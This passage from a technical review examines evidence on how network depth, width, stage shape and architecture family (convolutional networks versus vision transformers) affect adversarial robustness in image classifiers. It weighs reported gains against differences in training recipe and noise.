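The best-known claims about depth and width are that deeper networks are more robust than wider ones of equal size, that the last stage should be smaller than the others, and that there is a best ratio of depth to width. The studies behind these claims don't follow the full protocol above. Most use one recipe for every network and train few networks more than once or twice. Their results can still support a claim if the networks match in size, the gap is larger than the noise, and the gap recurs under a second recipe.

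### Twelve networks under one recipe

Gowal and colleagues based their claim about depth on a grid of four depths and three widths. They trained all twelve networks with their default recipe, then again with 500,000 extra images. Each cell gives robust accuracy without and then with those images.

| Depth | Width 10 (%) | Width 15 (%) | Width 20 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 | 51.46 / 59.37 |
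| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 | 51.74 / 59.68 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 | 52.42 / 60.29 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 | 52.67 / 60.37 |
| Average | 51.47 / 58.95 | 51.96 / 60.11 | 52.78 / 60.73 | |

Without extra images, the best and worst networks in the grid differ by only 2.44 points, although the largest network has seven times as many parameters as the smallest. On average, going from 28 to 46 layers adds 1.21 points and doubling the width adds 1.31. With extra images, the gains are 0.99 and 1.78.

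By these averages, depth and width help about equally, but the extra depth adds far fewer parameters. Going from 28 to 46 layers raises the number of blocks per stage from four to seven, which multiplies the parameters by 1.75, while doubling the width multiplies them by four. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore adds about 1.50 points through depth and 0.65 through width. With extra images, the figures are 1.23 and 0.89, so the advantage of depth shrinks by more than half.

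Noise makes the comparison less certain than these figures suggest. Without extra images, the scores deviate from a pattern in which depth and width each add a fixed amount. The standard deviation around that pattern is 0.39 points, compared with 0.23 between repeated runs of WRN-28-10. For example, WRN-34-15 scores slightly lower than both WRN-34-10 and WRN-28-15. Given this scatter, depth's advantage per doubling is about two standard errors without extra images and about one with them.

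Also, the score for WRN-28-10 is the average of ten runs, while each of the other scores is the better of two runs. Correcting for this would lower the average effects of depth and width by less than 0.05 points each, so it doesn't change the conclusion.

The claim about depth depends on comparing WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, the only pair in the grid that are almost the same size but differ in shape. In three other pairs, the deeper network is narrower and 16% to 22% smaller.

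| Deeper network | Wider network | Size of the deeper network relative to the wider one | Lead of the deeper network | Lead with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-28-20 | 0.98 | +0.96 | +0.66 |
| WRN-40-15 | WRN-28-20 | 0.84 | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-34-20 | 0.79 | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| WRN-46-10 | WRN-28-15 | 0.78 | +0.23 | −0.41 |

The lead of 0.96 points is nearly three standard errors if runs vary by 0.23 points, but less than two if they vary by 0.39. The other pairs are compatible with a small advantage for depth, since the deeper network performs about as well with fewer parameters. In the last two rows, its deficit with extra images is about what we would expect from its smaller size, so those pairs show no sign of an advantage.

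WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have almost the same clean accuracy, 86.73% and 86.87%, so the deeper network's lead in robust accuracy must come from predictions that change less under attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that a wide network's predictions become less stable when the loss gives stability too little weight. Ordinary adversarial training has no setting for this weight, so WRN-28-20 might have caught up under a loss tuned for each network.

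Gowal and colleagues also used their final recipe to train both WRN-34-20 and the deeper, narrower WRN-70-16. Under AutoAttack, WRN-70-16 led by only 0.34 points (57.20% to 56.86%), while the rates from the grid predict a lead of about 1.3. That prediction extrapolates well beyond the grid's 46 layers, and each score comes from a single network. Still, the result gives no reason to expect a better recipe to preserve the full benefit of depth seen in the grid. Gowal and colleagues wrote only that deeper networks "can perform better" at the same parameter count, which the evidence supports.

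### Making the last stage smaller

Each network in that grid has the same number of blocks and the same width factor in all its stages. Huang, Wang and colleagues asked whether some stages need more capacity than others. They started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each of its three stages, and independently set each stage to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, giving 125 combinations. They trained every network with ordinary adversarial training for 100 epochs at a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and tested it with PGD-20.

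The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many parameters as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by around six points, and some were more robust than networks with more than 80 million.

Neither extra computation nor luck in choosing the best of 125 networks can explain much of this result. Each block needs about the same number of FLOPs in every stage, so the best network, with 17 blocks instead of 15, does only about 13% more arithmetic than WRN-34-10. Luck would add only about 0.6 points if runs varied by 0.23 points.

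Huang, Wang and colleagues then kept five blocks per stage and narrowed one stage at a time. Narrowing either of the first two stages hurt robustness until the width factor had fallen to 4, while narrowing the last stage from 10 to 4 improved it. The resulting network, with width factors of 10, 10 and 4, reached 54.99% accuracy under PGD-20. The uniform WRN-34-12 reached 53.09% with four times as many parameters and about twice the FLOPs, so the narrowed network's advantage cannot come from extra parameters or computation.

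There is a limit to how far the last stage can shrink, since removing it altogether put the network about two points below WRN-34-10. Combining the best depths with the best widths gave no improvement over narrowing alone, so adjusting depth and adjusting width seem to provide much the same benefit.

For the main test, they doubled all three width factors to 20, 20 and 8, and compared the resulting network, WRN-34-R, with WRN-34-12 under four recipes. The last row of the table shows a repeat by Huang, Lu and colleagues, who averaged three runs per network.

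| Recipe | Weight decay | WRN-34-12, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-R, AutoAttack (%) | Gain, AutoAttack | Gain, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2×10⁻⁴ | 49.18 | 50.03 | +0.85 | +2.26 |
| TRADES | 2×10⁻⁴ | 51.83 | 53.46 | +1.63 | +1.65 |
| MART | 2×10⁻⁴ | 51.21 | 52.48 | +1.27 | +1.18 |
| 500,000 extra images | 5×10⁻⁴ | 60.96 | 61.56 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| TRADES, repeated | 2×10⁻⁴ | 51.97 | 53.23 | +1.26 | +1.34 |

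WRN-34-R wins every time, including in another team's repeat. On CIFAR-100, it also wins by 0.38 to 1.71 points under AutoAttack with all three losses tried. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be noise, although a single gain of this size could be.

The choice of attack matters most with ordinary training, where the gain falls from 2.26 points under PGD-20 to 0.85 under AutoAttack. Huang, Wang and colleagues used ordinary training and PGD-20 for their whole search. Their network with widths 10, 10 and 4 led WRN-34-12 by 1.90 points under PGD-20. If AutoAttack reduced that lead by the same 1.41 points, about half a point would remain, which would still be notable for a network with a quarter of the parameters.

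Three of the four original recipes also use a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, which weakened wide residual networks in Pang and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary adversarial training at 5×10⁻⁴, their plain WRN-34-10 reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, over two points more than WRN-34-R reached at 2×10⁻⁴. The results come from different codebases, but the difference is much larger than the 0.85 points that reshaping added. The gain from reshaping is smallest in the one recipe with the higher weight decay, but that recipe also uses extra images, a cosine schedule and 400 epochs of training, so the table can't show which of these differences reduced the gain.

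WRN-34-R also needs twice as many FLOPs as WRN-34-12. Huang, Lu and colleagues also trained WRN-46-14, which needs about as many FLOPs as WRN-34-R, so comparing those two models can separate the effect of shape from that of computation.

| | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.6G | 51.97 | 25.47 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 52.63 | 26.28 |
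| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 53.23 | 26.31 |

At nearly equal FLOPs, WRN-34-R's lead on CIFAR-10 falls from 1.26 points to 0.60. The remaining lead is about three standard errors if runs vary by 0.23 points, and WRN-34-R has about half the parameters. On CIFAR-100, the lead nearly disappears. A smaller last stage therefore slightly improves robustness on CIFAR-10 and saves parameters on both datasets.

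The idea also carries over to some other networks. Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of VGG-11, an older network without residual connections, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.84% to 40.65% with 37% fewer parameters. They also report gains for DenseNet-121 and a network found by automatic search, but the two reshaped networks have identical scores under both C&W and AutoAttack, so at least one row may contain a copying error. On ImageNet, a reshaped ResNet-50 gained 0.66 points under PGD-10 after one-step training.

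### The 7:3 ratio

Huang, Lu and colleagues ran their larger search, over 343 depth combinations and 512 width combinations, with their basic TRADES recipe (β = 6, weight decay 2×10⁻⁴). The most robust networks again had a small last stage. By averaging over these networks, they derived a rule that divides the blocks among the stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and the width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

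With these proportions fixed, they looked for the best balance between depth and width at a given number of FLOPs. They measured the balance as

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

where D_i is the number of blocks in stage i and W_i is its width factor. Robustness improved as r_D increased, peaked at about 0.7 and then fell quickly. This is the 7:3 ratio. Uniform networks are far from it: r_D is 0.17 for WRN-28-20, 0.29 for WRN-28-10, 0.32 for WRN-46-15 and 0.41 for WRN-70-16. The result therefore agrees with Gowal and colleagues that more depth helps networks of these shapes, this time with TRADES.

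The ratio has no meaning outside this family of networks, because it uses depth in blocks and width in multiples of 16 channels. Counting single layers or using another base width would give the same networks a different ratio.

WRN-A1, the smallest network the rule produces, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3. By the usual count it has 74 layers. Compared with WRN-28-10, it needs about as many FLOPs and half the parameters, but it stores about 1.8 times as many layer outputs during training and runs 2.6 times as many layers in sequence. A researcher short of memory or time might therefore prefer a wider network.

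Huang, Lu and colleagues estimate that scaling alone adds about 2.5 points over uniform wide residual networks under AutoAttack. The inherited β may explain part of this gain. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' experiments, tuning β helped the width-10 network by about a point more than the width-5 network, so a search at β = 6 favors narrow networks. The low weight decay could also have affected the ranking. Together, these effects could move the best depth-to-width ratio towards wider networks, though neither necessarily removes the advantage of depth.

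### How the RobustResNets' lead changes with the recipe

Huang, Lu and colleagues built the RobustResNets by combining the scaling rule with a new block. The block squeezes the image features into fewer channels before its main convolution, splits that convolution into smaller ones and lets the network reweight its channels. The table compares the smallest of these networks, RobustResNet-A1, with the FLOP-matched WRN-28-10 under three recipes. It also includes WRN-70-16, which needs more than seven times as much computation.

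| Recipe | RobustResNet-A1 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) | Lead over WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 (%) | Lead over WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.42 | 51.66 | +2.76 | 52.80 | +1.62 |
| Advanced | 59.39 | 57.50 | +1.89 | 60.07 | −0.68 |
| Advanced, with 500,000 extra images | 63.70 | 62.80 | +0.90 | 65.88 | −2.18 |

RobustResNet-A1's lead over WRN-28-10 falls by two thirds from the first row to the last but remains positive. Under the basic recipe, RobustResNet-A1 also beats WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters. However, large networks gain little from their size under that recipe, and WRN-70-16 beats WRN-28-10 by only 1.14 points. Under the advanced recipe, this gap grows to 2.57 points, and WRN-70-16 overtakes RobustResNet-A1. The basic recipe alone can therefore overstate the importance of design relative to size.

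Only the first row comes from a controlled comparison, in which Huang, Lu and colleagues trained all the networks themselves and averaged three runs. In the other rows, they took the wide residual networks' scores from earlier papers. The scores without extra images come from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021). That paper and the advanced recipe both use TRADES, 400 epochs, batches of 512 and a drop in the learning rate two thirds of the way through training. Their starting rates are 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, but these may be equivalent because Gowal and colleagues' code doubled the rate for batches of that size. The networks differ more clearly in their activation functions, since the wide residual networks used SiLU and the standard RobustResNet block uses ReLU.

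The choice of published baseline also affects the last row. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 63.05% for WRN-28-10 with 500,000 extra images, and using that figure would reduce the lead from 0.90 to 0.65 points. That is still more than the usual noise between two runs, but small differences in recipe could produce it.

Paiton and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they compared the decision boundaries of a ResNet-50 and a 70-layer wide residual network. They found that the two networks differed more after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and they attribute this to different hyperparameters in adversarial training. They measured the geometry of the boundary, so their results don't show how much robust accuracy would change.

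RobustResNet-A1 also can't show how much the 7:3 ratio contributes, because its block differs from that of a wide residual network. Huang, Lu and colleagues estimate that the block alone adds about 3 points, scaling alone about 2.5, and the two together about 3.5 or more, so the gains overlap. If the block is changed first, scaling may add only half a point to a point. The gain credited to each change can therefore depend on the order in which a paper introduces them.

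The RobustResNet experiments tested shape by itself only under the basic recipe, and used the advanced recipe only to train complete RobustResNets. The 7:3 ratio therefore still needs to be tested under a second recipe. The most direct test would use the same ordinary blocks in WRN-A1 and WRN-28-10, train both networks with the advanced recipe, and tune weight decay and β for each.

### Depth on ImageNet

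Peng, Xu and colleagues studied the same questions on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50 and keeping the parameter count near 26 million. To save time, they trained most of their networks for 15 epochs against a one-step attack and tested them with PGD-10 at a bound of 4/255.

ResNet-50 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Changing these to 5, 8, 13 and 1 raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33%. The shallow last stage is consistent with both CIFAR-10 studies, and this test used a larger dataset and larger images. However, the new network has 27 blocks instead of 16, and each needs roughly the same computation, so it does about 70% more arithmetic than ResNet-50. The two networks were matched only on parameters, as in the WRN-34-R comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from shape.

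The exact numbers of blocks matter less than the general pattern, because the differences between these networks are too small to show that one shape is best. A three-stage network with 3, 22 and 16 blocks reached 33.24%, 0.09 points less than the winner. Another three-stage network did better than the winner under a smaller bound of 2/255.

Peng, Xu and colleagues then enlarged their improved network in different ways. At 46 million parameters, adding depth gave 42.06% and adding width gave 41.43%. Width did better at 104 million parameters, where widening the 46-million-parameter network gave 43.81% and two deeper networks of that size gave 43.09% and 42.85%.

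One-step training may have caused this reversal. Peng, Xu and colleagues found that networks beyond a certain depth suffered catastrophic overfitting, and they recommend adding depth only until that happens. Even below this limit, the deeper of their two best networks at 26 million parameters was 0.10 points ahead at 4/255 but 0.49 points behind at 8/255, and they take this change as a sign of unstable training. Training with a multi-step attack is less prone to this failure and might allow deeper networks to do better, so their study shows the best depth only for one-step training.

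They did repeat three networks with standard multi-step training.

| | One-step training, PGD-10 (%) | Standard training, PGD-10 (%) | Standard training, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43 | 39.66 | 34.96 |
| Intermediate design | 36.61 | 45.67 | 41.44 |
| RobArch-S, the final design | 39.88 | 48.19 | 44.14 |

The three networks rank in the same order with standard training, and the gain from the first to the last is almost as large (8.53 points) as with one-step training (9.45). This is good evidence that the design as a whole works. But none of the three networks differs from another only in depth. The intermediate design also has a different first stage and channel reweighting, and RobArch-S adds SiLU and removes some normalisation layers.

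Peng and colleagues later proposed a shorter set of design rules in *Robust Principles* (2023), including a recommended range for the width-to-depth ratio. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a table of leading results, lists 71.1% on CIFAR-10 for their version of WRN-70-16 and 70.7% for the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues. The rules also cover the first stage, channel reweighting and the activation function, so even a fair comparison between these two networks wouldn't isolate the effect of the width-to-depth ratio.

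### Deep networks at record scale

The networks of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues are deeper than most. WRN-82-8 has an r_D of 0.62, close to the recommended 0.7, and beat WRN-70-16 by 0.9 points at equal training compute. Their scaling formula, which does not include shape, predicts a gain of roughly 0.4 points from training a smaller network on more images. The remaining gain of about half a point could come from shape, the additional image generators, chance or other factors.

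Their record network, WRN-94-16, has an r_D of only 0.48 and was trained on far more images than WRN-82-8, so its score is weak evidence about depth. A test that needs less compute would be to train WRN-34-13, which has about as many parameters as WRN-82-8, on the same images.

Newer studies don't always include a matched comparison of depth and width. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, published robust accuracies for a large set of adversarially trained networks, but the networks differ in the operations within each cell rather than in depth or width. *NERO-Net* (2026), a search for robust convolutional networks, cites both the smaller last stage and the RobustResNets. It also argues that architecture searches that rely on adversarial training make it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution. Testing networks without adversarial training would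 avoid that problem, but the results might not apply to adversarially trained networks.

### What theory says about depth

The theory does not explain these results well. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialised. In their analysis of networks whose weights barely move during training, depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation but harms it with He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks.

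The two methods differ only in scale. For a layer with m inputs, LeCun initialisation draws weights with a variance of 1/m and He initialisation with 2/m. ReLU removes about half of the squared signal at each layer. He initialisation makes up for this, but with LeCun initialisation the signal keeps shrinking, and after L layers the response to a small change in the image is smaller by a factor of about

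$$2^{-L/2}$$

A deeper network then looks more stable partly because all its outputs are smaller. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs, so it would remove most of this effect in a wide residual network.

The bound on sensitivity given earlier for Zhu, Liu and colleagues' theory is also inconsistent with the observed ranking. Calculated from the networks' depths and the widths of their last stages, it is nearly twice as high for WRN-46-15 as for WRN-28-20, although the deeper WRN-46-15 was more robust. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't contradict the experiment, but it can't explain the result either.

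Huang, Wang and colleagues offer a bound of their own to explain why a smaller last stage helps. For a fully connected network with n layers, where layer j has h_j units and weights with standard deviation σ_j, they show that the expected Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

The Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which the output can change with the input. The bound grows with width only if σ_j stays the same. With He initialisation, σ_j is √(2/h) for layers of equal width h, which cancels the growth with width, so each layer contributes a factor of 2√2 whatever its width.

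In the version for convolutional networks, each layer's factor also grows with the image resolution. At the usual initialisation, this makes the factor more than four times as large in the first stage as in the last. Going by the bound, one would therefore shrink the first stage, but shrinking the last stage worked better in the experiments. Training changes the weights, so the bound may be different for a trained network.

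In the measurements, narrowing the last stage lowered the whole network's sensitivity and made its predictions more stable. Narrowing the second stage also lowered the whole network's sensitivity, but it didn't improve stability or robustness. Lower sensitivity alone therefore doesn't explain why the last stage is the right one to shrink.

### The verdicts

Some gains from architecture are hard to explain as effects of the recipe. Under the basic recipe, Huang, Lu and colleagues compared RobustResNets with wide residual networks at four sizes, using three losses and up to three attacks. The RobustResNets scored higher in all 28 comparisons, by 1.5 to 7.3 points, with roughly half the parameters and similar FLOPs. In a separate, well-matched test in a network the size of WRN-70-16, their new block added 3.70 points under PGD-20 and 3.26 under C&W while raising parameters and FLOPs by only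 about 1%. These gains are as large as many gains from changing the recipe, but they come more from the design of the block than from depth or width.

The claim favoring a small last stage has the broadest support among the claims about shape, because three teams found it on two datasets. The evidence for a particular depth-to-width ratio is much weaker.

| Claim | Recipe | What was matched | Size of effect (points) | Verdict |
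|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper networks beat wider ones of equal size (Gowal and colleagues) | Ordinary training, with and without extra images | Parameters, FLOPs and training time | +0.96; +0.66 with extra images | Probably true, but small; separate tuning could change it |
| A smaller last stage helps at equal parameters (Huang, Wang and colleagues) | Four recipes and an independent repeat | Parameters; twice the FLOPs | +0.60 to +1.63 | Holds under every recipe, but extra computation explains part of it |
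| A smaller last stage helps at equal FLOPs (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | TRADES, weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | FLOPs; half the parameters | +0.60 on CIFAR-10; +0.03 on CIFAR-100 | Holds on CIFAR-10; on CIFAR-100 it only saves parameters |
| The best ratio of depth to width is 7:3 (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | TRADES, β = 6, weight decay 2×10⁻⁴ | FLOPs | About +2.5 for the whole scaling rule | Unconfirmed; needs a test of shape alone under a second recipe |
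| RobustResNet-A1 beats WRN-28-10 (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | Basic; advanced; advanced with extra images | FLOPs; half the parameters | +2.76; +1.89; +0.90 | Direction holds, but the lead shrinks and includes the new block |
| RobustResNet-A1 beats WRN-70-16 (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | The same three recipes | Nothing; WRN-70-16 is far larger | +1.62; −0.68; −2.18 | Fails under better recipes |
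| Adding depth beats adding width on ImageNet (Peng, Xu and colleagues) | One-step training | Parameters | +0.63 at 46M; −0.72 at 104M | Depends on size, and perhaps on one-step training |
| RobArch-S beats ResNet-50 (Peng, Xu and colleagues) | One-step and standard training | Parameters | +9.45 and +8.53 under PGD-10 | Holds under both recipes, but combines many changes |

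## Comparing convolutional networks with transformers

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are especially hard to compare fairly because neither family trains well with the other's usual recipe. Researchers normally train transformers with the AdamW optimiser, a cosine learning-rate schedule, the GELU activation and heavy augmentation, which usually combines CutMix, MixUp (which blends two images) and RandAugment (which applies random distortions). They usually train convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 using gradient descent with momentum, a stepwise schedule, ReLU and little or no heavy augmentation.

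The ImageNet results below use a perturbation bound of 4/255 unless stated otherwise.

### The early claim that transformers are more robust

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that two studies reporting an advantage for transformers had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million. The training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed. They replaced the large transformer with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both networks on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. After ordinary training, the networks had almost identical clean accuracies (76.9% and 76.8%). DeiT-S was more robust to very small perturbations, but AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 4/255 reduced the accuracy of both networks to 0%.

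Bai and colleagues then trained both networks against a one-step attack. ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with heavy augmentation, so they kept its own optimiser and augmentation. DeiT-S's training also collapsed, which they fixed by gradually increasing the strength of its augmentation over the first ten epochs. They tried ResNet-50 with two activation functions and DeiT-S with two recipes, giving four comparisons under PGD-100.

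| ResNet-50's activation | DeiT-S's recipe | ResNet-50 (%) | DeiT-S (%) | Lead of DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its own | 32.26 | 40.32 | +8.1 |
| GELU | Its own | 40.27 | 40.32 | +0.1 |
| ReLU | ResNet-50's | 32.26 | 31.9 | −0.4 |
| GELU | ResNet-50's | 40.27 | 31.9 | −8.4 |

The transformer can look eight points better or eight points worse, depending on the training settings. The last row matches the most settings, since both networks use GELU and the same optimiser, schedule and augmentation, but it is unfair to DeiT-S. In the second row, which is the fairest comparison, the two networks are equally robust. Their AutoAttack scores are also nearly identical, at 35.51% for ResNet-50 with GELU and 35.50% for DeiT-S. With ReLU, ResNet-50 scored only 26.41%, so the activation accounts for all of the transformer's apparent advantage.

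Augmentation had a similar effect on attacks that paste textured patches onto the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix and RandAugment raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

### What remained under distribution shift

Bai and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained networks on unusual images that no attacker had altered. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify, ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, and Stylized-ImageNet changes the textures of objects. The researchers searched for the best combination of schedule, optimiser and augmentation for ResNet-50.

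| Test | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 34% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 | 57% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy (%) | 8.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 | 53% |

Their conclusion that the recipe is not the main reason for the gap is too strong, since a better recipe closed more than half of the gap on two of the three tests. But DeiT-S still led on all three, and another experiment suggests that the architecture matters. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate ResNet-50 reached 10.9%.

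### Recipes that hold transformers back

A transformer's usual recipe can also be a poor choice for adversarial training, because researchers developed it for ordinary training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, started from XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters. With the usual recipe it scored 28.70% under AutoAttack, 6.8 points less than Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU. They then made three changes in turn:

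- Increasing the perturbation bound gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.66 points.
- Removing the heavy augmentation added 9.42 points.
- Raising the weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 added 3.00 points.

The transformer's final score of 41.78% was 6.3 points higher than that of the same ResNet-50. But when Debenedetti and colleagues applied both recipes to other networks, a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, scored highest with the new recipe.

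| Network | Usual recipe, AutoAttack (%) | Light recipe, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 (pooling instead of attention) | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 0.08 (collapsed) | 44.44 |

The four networks rank in exactly opposite orders under the two recipes. (PoolFormer kept the lower weight decay in both, because its training was unstable at the higher one.) ConvNeXt-T came first with a recipe that the researchers had tuned on a small XCiT, so the tuning can't explain ConvNeXt-T's lead over XCiT-S12.

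The recipe seems to matter partly because it changes how well the training attack works. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss after short attacks with the loss after 200 steps. Short attacks came much closer to the 200-step loss on the XCiT trained with the light recipe, so this network had seen stronger adversarial images during training.

The number of attack steps used in training also affected the comparison between model sizes. With one step, XCiT-L12 scored 43.78%, less than the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has less than half as many parameters. With two steps, XCiT-L12 scored 47.60%.

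### Starting from a clean model, and the convolutional stem

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found a way to make heavy augmentation work. They started adversarial training from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, instead of random weights. They also replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few small convolutions called a convolutional stem. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy as they added each change.

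| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ViT-S (%) | Lead of ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem (%) | ViT-S with stem (%) | Lead of ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 31.8 | +5.3 | 37.6 | 34.4 | +3.2 |
| Clean start | 41.6 | 39.1 | +2.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| Clean start, heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 39.2 | +7.3 | 47.5 | 44.0 | +3.5 |
| The same for 300 epochs | 48.6 | 44.0 | +4.6 | 49.5 | 48.1 | +1.4 |

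With the stem, the leading architecture changes twice as the recipe improves. If two networks' results differ on a fifth of the 5,000 test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain both reversals. But the table doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated runs.

When both models had the stem, starting from weights trained on clean images added 9.9 points to ViT-S and 4.6 to ConvNeXt-T. Heavy augmentation then added 5.3 points to ConvNeXt-T but nothing to ViT-S, which needed longer training to benefit. A comparison after 50 epochs therefore favors the convolutional network. The effect of heavy augmentation also depends on the starting weights, since ConvNeXt failed to train with it from random weights.

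The stem's own effect is harder to measure. No trained networks with the stem were available, so Singh and colleagues took the existing weights, added a randomly initialized stem and gave these networks 100 more epochs of ordinary training. Some of the stem's apparent benefit in the last three rows may therefore come from the extra training. The first row doesn't have this problem, and there the stem adds 2.6 points to ViT-S and 0.5 to ConvNeXt-T.

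Which family is more robust also depends on how the attacker may change the image. In the larger versions with stems, trained for 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B 56.1% to 54.7% under the l-infinity attack used in training. But ViT-B led 56.3% to 49.1% when the test limited the Euclidean size of the change (l2), and 32.1% to 23.3% when it limited the sum of the absolute changes (l1). Singh and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner".

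### Benchmarks with one setting for every network

Two large benchmarks tried to make comparisons fair by giving every network nearly the same recipe. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same schedule and light augmentation, but had to use AdamW for the transformers because they fail with ordinary gradient descent. It reports that transformers resist adversarial attacks better, while convolutional networks cope better with natural corruptions.

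The adversarial ranking comes from networks without adversarial training, so it is weak evidence about adversarially trained ones. The ranking also changes with the perturbation bound. DeiT beat ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at a bound of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

On natural corruptions, the convolutional network beats the transformer in RobustART, the opposite of Bai and colleagues' result, probably because of the shared augmentation. Subtracting the ImageNet-C error from 100 gives nearly the same score for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 (42.1) and Tang and colleagues' (41.4). But Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S scores 52.0, while the much larger ViT-B/16 in RobustART scores 30.0. The ViT-B/16's clean accuracy was only 66.7%, ten points below DeiT-S's, which suggests that light augmentation left it badly trained. Adding dropout alone raised its corruption score to 40.5.

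Tang and colleagues found that AdamW made ResNet less robust but raised MobileNetV3's accuracy under one PGD attack from 11.4% to 21.6%. They conclude that fair comparisons should use the same training techniques for each network, but this result better supports tuning each network separately.

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. All the networks were trained with AdamW and the same augmentation for 100 epochs, but they ranged from 0.68 to 55.85 million parameters. The table shows four of them. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks.

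| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack (%) | Worst case over all attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet | 23.5M | 45.81 | 15.11 |
| Wide residual network | 55.9M | 44.13 | 20.88 |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 12.4M | 38.18 | 33.54 |
| ViT | 9.8M | 38.00 | 29.24 |

Convolutional networks lead under AutoAttack, and several transformers lead in the worst case. The transformers' lead agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar attacks. But 44.13% is a poor score for a wide residual network. AdamW, the shared optimiser, also did badly on Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, so it may be why this network lost its usual lead over smaller ones. Liu and colleagues also compared the networks using each one's optimal settings, but the main ranking uses the shared settings.

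### A separate search for each configuration

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) criticises both benchmarks for using a single set of hyperparameters. It covers robust fine-tuning, in which researchers take a pre-trained network and train it adversarially on a small dataset. The design combines:

- 40 pre-trained networks, built from 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters;
- two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES;
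- three ways of fine-tuning: all weights for 50 epochs, all weights for 5 epochs, or only the final layer for 50 epochs;
- six datasets with about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each.

The researchers tested each of the 1,440 configurations on clean images, under AutoAttack in the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms, and on common corruptions, for a total of 7,200 measurements. An automatic search had 140 minutes per configuration to choose the learning rates, weight decays and schedule, so larger networks got fewer trials. They kept the TRADES weight β at 1 because tuning it would have given TRADES an extra setting that the other loss lacks.

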